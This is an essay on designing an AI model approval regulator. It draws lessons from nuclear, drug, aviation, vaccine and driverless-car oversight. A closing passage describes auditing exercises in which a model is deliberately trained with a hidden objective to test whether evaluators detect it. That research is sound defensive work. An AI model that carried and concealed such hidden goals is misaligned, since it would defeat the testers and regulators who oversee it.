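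A commission makes that harder because its members don't all owe their seats to the same president. The president nominates the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for staggered five-year terms, so a new president inherits members someone else chose. But commissions can be timid. In late 2001, the commission's staff feared that some reactors had cracks and drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection by the end of the year. After the owner objected, the staff let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had contributed to the delay.

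Fixed terms protect commissioners only if the courts enforce them. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That year the Supreme Court let him remove members of several other commissions while their lawsuits continued. Trump now plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unless a law sets its members' terms and party balance, the board would have less protection than the nuclear commission had.

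### Evaluators whom the developer pays

Governments often turn to private checkers because officials lack the skills. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They recommend that both regulators and third parties watch developers closely while governments build up their own staff.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator that had shown it was independent of the AI industry. The evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict, but they could not stop a release. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic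 risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether evaluators were still independent.

Europe's system for medical devices shows how a licensed checker can fail. Governments approve the certifiers, and the manufacturer picks one and pays it. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland repeatedly approved its quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. Europe later required surprise inspections.

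The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than an AI model's dangers.

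By that standard the American proposals are weak. The FRONTIER Act bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developers they audit, but developers still choose and pay their auditors. If there are five big clients, an auditor that works for all of them could lose a fifth of its income by annoying one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with so few laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

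### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law has long let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate checks to the manufacturer's own engineers. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could act for the FAA, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The FAA kept some of the early checks on the plane for itself but had delegated most of them by the end.

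To make the 737 MAX handle like older 737s, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the safety assessment did not know. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents who did safety work the FAA had delegated to Boeing said they had felt undue pressure.

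On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

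Other regulators quickly stopped deferring. China grounded the plane the next day, the European Union did so the day after that, and the United States followed on 13 March. European regulators, who had mostly accepted American certificates, insisted on their own review and test flights before the MAX could return. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, 57% of Americans who had read about the crashes said they were unlikely to fly on a MAX. Airlines still filled the planes again, partly because few travellers check which aircraft they have booked.

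Delegation does not always end like this. From February 2009 to April 2018, while the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' staff, American airlines had no fatal passenger crash. An AI regulator with too few experts might delegate for the same reason the FAA did, and then lack the people to notice when a developer had changed its product. In response to the MAX crashes, Congress in 2020 gave the FAA more control over which company engineers could act for it and made it illegal for companies to interfere with those engineers' work.

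### An international verdict

The foreign regulators' response to the MAX suggests that a second authority can protect the public when the first one errs. Americans may also find joint oversight appealing. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults on who should manage advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but international and public-private partnerships were the most popular specific choices.

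The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but it depends on governments to declare their sites and to act on its findings. Its inspectors were visiting declared sites in Iraq while the government ran a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. European drug approval is stronger. Experts from national agencies assess a medicine together, and the European Commission then issues a decision that binds the member states. But those states had already agreed to share laws and courts, and the United States and China have no such arrangement. An international AI body could probably offer a second opinion on a model long before it had the power to refuse approval.

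### Fees, deadlines and departing staff

Whoever decides whether to approve AI models will need funding. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and review times fell by roughly half over the next decade. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's drug reviews. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency loses no money by refusing a single drug. But the fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand.

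Deadlines seem to make regulators' decisions worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons. FDA staff found errors in the data, which weakened the result, but in a longer analysis in 2012 Carpenter's team again found more safety problems among these drugs. The difficulty of cases that take longer to review cannot be the whole explanation, because drugs approved soon after a deadline had also taken a long time and did better. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found a similar pattern in several countries, where regulators approved more drugs in December and before national holidays, and those drugs had more serious side effects.

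Approving drugs faster also saves lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee system's faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that harmful drugs had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The case for deadlines in AI approval rests on a similar worry about delay. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance predicts that cautious officials would block useful models to protect themselves. He notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, although companies were testing more. That is weak evidence of excessive caution, because the number of approvals also depends on how many of the drugs work.

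What happens when a review deadline passes matters as much as the time allowed. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises one proposal that would let a developer release its model if the government's testers had not finished, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staffing. Frances Kelsey faced the same problem when reviewing thalidomide, and got around it by asking for more data. A better rule might let the agency extend a review once, with published reasons, and require it to refund the fee if it finished late.

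Testing every frontier model might not take many people. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and each review takes 20 testers 25 working days, as Heron's did. That is 15,000 working days, or about 70 full-time testers. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $35 million a year, excluding computing. A June draft in the House would give the federal AI standards centre $100 million a year, though not to approve models, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, authorises no money for its new office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge almost no fees, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

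Those 70 testers would be attractive recruits for the companies they tested. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed 55 FDA doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs, and found that 15 of the 26 who left went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The medical officer who oversaw the review of OxyContin later took a job at its manufacturer.

Officials who move to industry were not necessarily lenient, and the evidence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, found that those who later joined firms that defend clients against it had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skill. AI testers are more like the patent examiners,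 since their most likely employers are the companies applying for approval. Banning testers from joining those companies for a year or two would help, though a much longer ban might deter the best candidates.

### Licensing as a political weapon

Critics of approval fear that a body with the power to refuse dangerous models could also refuse ones that are merely unwelcome. Londoño expects officials to punish companies they dislike, which he says would also hurt those companies' employees and investors. He accuses the FDA of demanding extra reviews of some drugs for political reasons. An AI regulator could also try to influence models' answers about politics, as China already does openly through its registration tests.

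In September 2025, for example, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, which licenses American television stations, criticised a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said that companies could respond "the easy way or the hard way". Two owners of local stations, one of which needed the FCC's approval for a merger, dropped Kimmel's show, and the ABC network suspended it for several days. Carr denied threatening anyone's licence. The FCC has seats for both parties, but that offered little protection, and the commission made no formal decision that a court could review.

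Rivals could use the power too. According to Anthropic, Amazon's research led to the June restrictions. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells its own models. It may have had good reason to report the flaw, but if a regulator acted on private complaints without publishing them, competitors would wonder who had complained about whom.

Unease about the current system crosses party lines. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued that the controls on Anthropic had made clear to developers how voluntary the government's programme was. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office.

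Supporters of a statute reply with four safeguards, each of which has a weakness.

- Published criteria: officials who have announced the pass mark in advance cannot easily move it for one company. But Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, because detailed rules for a new technology go out of date, and broad principles leave more room for favouritism. A regulator could fix the subjects and pass marks for a year at a time.
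- Deadlines: these prevent officials from killing a model by never answering, at the price of some rushed decisions.
- Written reasons: under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only after making a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to state the conditions for lifting the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.
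- Court review: the bill would let a developer demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court. Speed is essential, because the June restrictions lasted only 18 days.

The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary could again use export controls and argue that the act did not apply.

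Approval regulation would need stronger safeguards than this bill contains, because an official could hurt a company simply by not approving its model. Under the bill, a model stays on sale until the Secretary acts, so an official who wants to hurt a company must put reasons in writing.

### Federal law and the states

If one national body decides, people who disagree may look to their state government for stricter or looser rules, but Congress is considering whether to pre-empt state law. Roll Call reported that the June draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use them. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, such as audits and incident reports, but states could still protect children, apply their general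 laws and set rules for their own use of AI.

Supporters want to avoid 50 sets of rules, and they have a strong case when the decision is whether to release a model. A developer can hardly sell an online model in Texas while keeping it from everyone in California, and separate state approvals would mean testing the same model many times. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats state laws as experiments for Congress to learn from. It finds that the strictest proposals have failed, while modest ones, close to what companies already do, have passed.

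Opponents object that Congress may abolish the state rules and replace them with something weaker. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the June draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judges that its pre-emption clause makes it harmful overall. The draft would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, which might reduce that harm. But the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

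Decisions about nuclear waste suggest that a real power to refuse can help a project win local consent. Sweden let municipalities veto a nuclear waste store. Voters in two northern municipalities rejected it in the 1990s, and the company looked elsewhere until Östhammar's council agreed in 2020. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada and overrode the governor's objection in 2002, but the store has never opened. The veto was not the only difference, because Östhammar already had a nuclear power station and expected jobs. A town cannot veto a model that everyone can reach online, but it can decide whether its schools and police use the model. A federal law that took away that choice would leave residents with as little say as people who live near an American phone mast.

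### What public participation can achieve

In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed decades of research on public participation in environmental decisions. It concluded that participation usually improved the quality and legitimacy of decisions when officials planned it well and were prepared to use the results, but could increase mistrust when they did not. Most of this research compared cases, so some of the benefit may have come from relations that were already good where consultations were well run.

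The results of a public consultation depend heavily on who takes part. When Britain held a national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, about 37,000 people returned feedback forms, and more than half said they never wanted the crops grown there. Independent evaluators found that these people were much more hostile to the crops than the general public. Written comments are also easy to fake. In 2017 the FCC received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI has since made convincing fakes easier to write.

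An AI regulator could avoid both problems by choosing a panel of citizens at random, paying them for their time and letting them question experts. The panel could not judge whether a model can break into a computer network, but it could advise on which dangers the tests should cover and how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit. The regulator should consult the panel before setting the pass marks and answer each recommendation in writing. Nobody has tested whether this would make people more willing to accept the approval of a frontier model, and the Swedish experiments suggest that people who wanted a different outcome would still be hard to persuade.

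## How could a new regulator build a track record and survive its first failure?

The FDA had been reviewing new drugs for more than 20 years before the thalidomide case made it widely known. An AI approval body would start with no record, and developers would replace the models it reviewed within months. In the earlier calculation, a regulator needed about 20 clean approvals to make up for one bad one, and a new body might approve a dangerous model before it had made 20 approvals.

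Medicines regulators faced a similar situation in 2021, when vaccines they had cleared only weeks earlier turned out to have a rare and sometimes fatal side effect.

### The vaccine pauses of 2021

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine while they investigated six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million people who had taken it. They lifted the pause ten days later. The CDC's advisers explained the decision in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, which compared the hospital admissions and deaths the vaccine would prevent over six months with the expected number of clotting cases.

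European governments were less coordinated. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on 11 March after similar cases. By 15 March, 18 countries had done so, according to *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022). Three days later the European Medicines Agency announced that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 15 governments resumed using the vaccine within hours. Denmark dropped it permanently because of the possible link to clots, an epidemic under control and the supply of other vaccines, according to the Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*.

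Vaccines under investigation lost much of the public's trust, but other vaccines did not. Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, reports YouGov polling in which the share of Americans who thought Johnson & Johnson's vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% after the pause became public, while the shares for Pfizer's and Moderna's stayed close to 60%. In another poll, 88% of people who knew about the pause called it a responsible decision. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* reports that Danes surveyed after the suspension rated the safety of AstraZeneca's vaccine 5.4 out of 10, compared with 8.3 for Pfizer's. Yet 89% were still willing to be vaccinated, the same share as in February.

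Researchers disagree about how far the pauses put people off vaccination in general. American surveys found little change. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that the intentions of 1,143 unvaccinated people were stable when researchers surveyed them again a few days into the pause. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no change in the trend of hesitancy, though already hesitant people became more worried about safety. In Europe, however, *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) found that acceptance fell by 8 percentage points across eight Western countries, and by 11 points in the five that suspended the vaccine.

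Timing explains part of the disagreement. Petersen and his co-authors compared answers from 10 March, the day before the Nordic suspensions, with answers from the next six days. The Danish survey compared February with late March. Acceptance had been rising in most of the countries since December, so a comparison a month apart could miss a sudden fall that cancelled the rise. The fall also seems to have been brief. Using weekly answers from across the EU, Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, found that hesitancy rose by 4 points in the week after the suspensions and that little of the increase remained later. The 8-point estimate is also uncertain because its baseline is a single day's answers, and the true fall could plausibly have been from 3 to 13 points.

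The surveys also asked different questions. The Danish survey asked people to say yes or no to vaccination. Petersen and his co-authors asked whether people would follow the health authorities' advice to take an approved vaccine, and counted only those who agreed. Someone who had begun to doubt the advice might still say yes to vaccination. Their question therefore comes close to measuring deference to the health authorities, which the suspensions may have weakened without changing many decisions. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, that Dutch people's intentions hardly changed, while their trust in the government's campaign dropped by 0.2 on a five-point scale.

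Behaviour changed least. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. They estimated that pausing lowered the uptake of first doses by about half a percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison could have missed an effect for two reasons. Doses were scarce that spring, so when a frightened person refused one, someone else in the queue may have taken it. People in the nine other countries had also read the same news.

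The most alarming estimate of the pause's effect comes from Kohler (2022), *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis. It modelled vaccination like the spread of a new technology and calculated that 11 million more Americans would have had a vaccine by mid-June without the pause. Vaccination certainly slowed that spring, but the COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no effect on intentions and attributes the slowdown to the fact that most people keen to be vaccinated had already had a dose. Kohler's model had to estimate how many willing people were left. If that estimate was too high, the model would have counted the shortfall as an effect of the pause. The forecast of first doses after Pfizer's full approval may have made the same error about the FDA's decision.

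People's reactions to the vaccine pause depended heavily on what they already thought of the authorities. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, told Americans about the blood clots and the pause and asked how the information affected them.

| Reaction to reading about the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
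|---|---|---|
| More willing to take Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine (unvaccinated people) | 44% | 13% |
| Less willing to take Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine (unvaccinated people) | 22% | 64% |
| More trust in the monitoring of vaccine safety | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust in the monitoring of vaccine safety | 13% | 52% |

People probably overstated these reactions, because hesitancy among the unvaccinated stopped rising once the pause ended. Still, the same correction reassured one group and confirmed the other's suspicions.

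A verdict from a second authority may help repair the damage. Albanese and colleagues found that willingness to be vaccinated in and around Luxembourg rose by almost 50 points when the European agency announced its conclusion. That estimate relies on about 130 answers from the days around the announcement, and the true rise could plausibly have been as small as 21 points. Governments also reinstated the vaccine that evening, so the announcement was only part of the cause.

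An AI regulator that suspended one model could expect that model to lose the most trust, and the others to lose less and recover sooner, if users had an alternative. The regulator would find it much harder to survive a flaw shared by every approved model. It should also warn its foreign counterparts before suspending a model, since Petersen and his co-authors found that part of the fall in acceptance was a response to other countries' suspensions.

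### Driverless cars in California

The regulator's complaint against Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, was partly about the company's honesty, whereas nobody accused the vaccine makers of hiding the clots.

California divides decisions about driverless taxis between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are safe, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials, who had no vote, had objected, and the fire department had logged 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way.

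On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the grounds included that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports the agency's complaint that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, the company replied that it had shared the video promptly and voluntarily, but it halted its taxis across the country.

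Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play officials the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December.

The crash did not obviously turn Americans against driverless cars. In yearly surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in one rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, before the San Francisco vote. It was 66% in early 2024, after the crash, and 61% a year later. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in mid-2023 to about 250,000 in April 2025. The DMV's firmness with Cruise may have helped, but so did Waymo's driving record and its expansion to new cities, and nobody has separated their effects.

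In November 2026 the DMV took a smaller step against Waymo. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, after earlier corrective measures failed to keep its cars out of construction zones. Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

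California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit but did not revoke it, and this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, though the order covered only California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had used freeways, including Phoenix and Miami. Its cars could still carry passengers on city streets.

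### Narrow claims, forecasts and refusals

California could correct Waymo easily because it could treat freeways separately from other roads. An AI regulator could similarly begin by certifying only that a model had passed tests of hacking ability, then add other dangers as its testers became competent to judge them. The California case shows that narrow permissions are easier to correct, but it offers no evidence that people trust them more. The experiments with certification labels suggest that many people would read too much into a narrow certificate.

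A regulator could also publish forecasts and let others score them. Safety agencies seldom do this, but bank supervisors score forecasts made by the banks they oversee. Under international rules from the 1990s, a bank must estimate each day a trading loss that it expects to exceed only one day in 100. Supervisors count how often the bank's losses exceed its estimate over about 250 trading days, and if that happens five times or more, the bank may have to hold more capital. In 2008 many banks exceeded their estimates far more often than that, which showed that their forecasts were bad, but only after the losses had begun.

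Some forecasts about AI could be checked within months. When it approved a model, for example, a regulator might estimate a 30% chance that outsiders would find a general way around the model's safeguards within three months. After a few dozen such forecasts, anyone could check whether events given a 30% chance had happened about 30% of the time. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers estimate before training how a model's abilities will grow, which would let the regulator score developers' forecasts too.

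A new regulator should also publish how many applications it refuses. The European Medicines Agency publishes both its refusals and the applications that companies withdraw. A company that expects a refusal can often withdraw first, so a regulator that listed only its refusals would look more lenient than it was. In the Dutch experiment on inspectorates, news of a penalty raised trust in two of three regulators, which is some evidence that people trust regulators more when they see them act firmly.

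### Finding out what went wrong after release

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of such mistakes for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

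Flying has become much safer since then, but many other things improved at the same time, so the trend is weak evidence of reporting's effect. The vaccine pause is more direct evidence. Six reports among nearly seven million vaccinated people were enough to reveal the clotting disorder, which the trials had been too small to establish.

Reporting builds trust only if outsiders can see the results. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank paper on medical AI, describes an FDA programme that kept many reports of harm from medical devices out of public view until 2019, and argues that this left hospitals and doctors uneasy. Reports about AI would also miss some cases, because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model. Developers would have to supply many of the reports, since they can search their own records for misuse.

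Reports also cannot show how common a harm is. After a new blood thinner, Pradaxa, went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. It checked insurance and hospital records through Sentinel, its system for monitoring medicines in use, and found in 2012 that new patients did not seem to bleed more often than those starting warfarin, the older drug. Doctors had probably reported more cases because Pradaxa was new. Monitoring a product after it goes on sale can therefore ease safety concerns as well as confirm them.

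The FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand its monitoring of devices much. Paragon suggests rerunning an AI device's original tests at increasingly long intervals, which would reveal unstable products early and leave stable ones needing less attention. Hospitals would also pool their records of errors. Testers of frontier models could follow a similar schedule, perhaps retesting after one, two and four months, with new questions each time.

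Expiry dates give a regulator a regular chance to apply what it has learned. The European Union's conditional approvals for medicines last one year, and companies must apply to renew them. Without an expiry date, withdrawing an approval can be slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial failed to confirm the benefit in 2019, but the maker contested withdrawal, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

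In the first ten years, European regulators issued 30 conditional approvals, converted 11 into ordinary ones and revoked none. This record does not prove that annual renewal catches mistakes, because the regulators may have chosen well or renewal may have become routine. An AI body with dozens of models to renew would also be tempted to let renewal become routine, so it would need to publish what it had retested each time.

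### Investigators who did not grant the approval

A regulator that investigates its own failure has a reason to blame someone else. Congress gave the job of investigating American aviation accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent since 1975. The NTSB cannot write rules or fine anyone, but it publishes its findings, and about four-fifths of its recommendations have been adopted. After the 737 MAX crashes, it criticised the assumptions about pilots that the Federal Aviation Administration had accepted. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the NTSB faulted the company, the safety driver and the state's weak oversight.

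The adoption rate is high partly because the board chooses recommendations that others might accept. Still, it is reasonable to think people believe the board more readily because it did not certify the aircraft.

The United States had a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 it found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to American officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into phone networks. An executive order had created the board, and no law fixed its members' terms. An AI accident board would need a statute, and the right to demand a developer's records without going through the approval body.

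### A scorecard over 40 decisions

Suppose that the careful and lax regulators from the earlier calculation each review 40 models, of which four are dangerous. As before, the careful one catches about eight dangerous models in ten and the lax one about two, and each wrongly refuses about one safe model in 20. When either approves a model, it forecasts a 3% chance that outsiders will show the model to be dangerous within a year. Independent testers also examine every refused model. Rounded to whole models, the typical scorecards would be:

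| After 40 decisions | Careful regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Models approved | 35 | 37 |
| Dangerous models it expected among those approved | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous models found among those approved | 1 | 3 |
| Models refused | 5 | 3 |
| Refused models that independent testers found dangerous | 3 | 1 |
| Refused models that independent testers found safe | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous models caught | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

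Approvals alone do little to distinguish the two regulators. A lax regulator would have at most one failure in 35 approvals nearly one time in five, just by luck. The forecasts help somewhat, but even a regulator whose 3% forecasts were accurate would see three or more failures in 37 approvals about one time in ten. The last row distinguishes them far better, because if four models are dangerous, the lax regulator would catch three or more of them only about 3% of the time.

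The last row depends on developers letting outsiders test models they may never sell, and on outsiders finding the dangerous models that the regulator approved. The regulator can guarantee neither. If outsiders found only one of the lax regulator's three failures, that regulator would seem to have caught one dangerous model in two. A strict regulator may also deter developers from submitting dangerous models, leaving it few to catch. Scoring would also be slow, since at 30 models a year, 40 decisions would take 16 months, and the forecasts for the last of them would take another year to resolve.

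### Harms that are rare or appear late

A scorecard of this size can't measure protection against disasters. Suppose that each model approved by a careful regulator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and each model approved by a lax regulator has a 1 in 200 chance. After 40 approvals, the careful regulator would have a 96% chance of having had no disasters, and the lax one an 82% chance. At 30 approvals a year, the lax regulator would on average go nearly seven years before its first disaster.

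Some harms also take years to appear. American doctors gave the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women for more than two decades before researchers linked it in 1971 to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters. An AI model could look harmless until someone stole it or found a better way to attack its safeguards. Investigators might also never discover which model had helped a criminal, and then the failure would not appear on anyone's record.

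A regulator could get some evidence sooner by having outsiders test its testers. In 2015 American newspapers and broadcasters reported that government inspectors posing as passengers got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests revealed weak screening without a hijacking. Researchers can do the same with AI by training a model to have a hidden flaw and checking whether testers find it. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with four teams. Three found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, did not.

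If an independent body slipped 20 models with known dangers into the regulator's ordinary work, a careful regulator would catch about 16 and a lax one about four, and the public could see the result within months. The testers would have to be unable to tell planted models from real submissions, which would be difficult when only a handful of companies make frontier models. The score would also cover only dangers that somebody had thought to plant. Testers who find those might still miss an unforeseen danger in a more capable model, so a good score on this year's models may not carry over to next year's.
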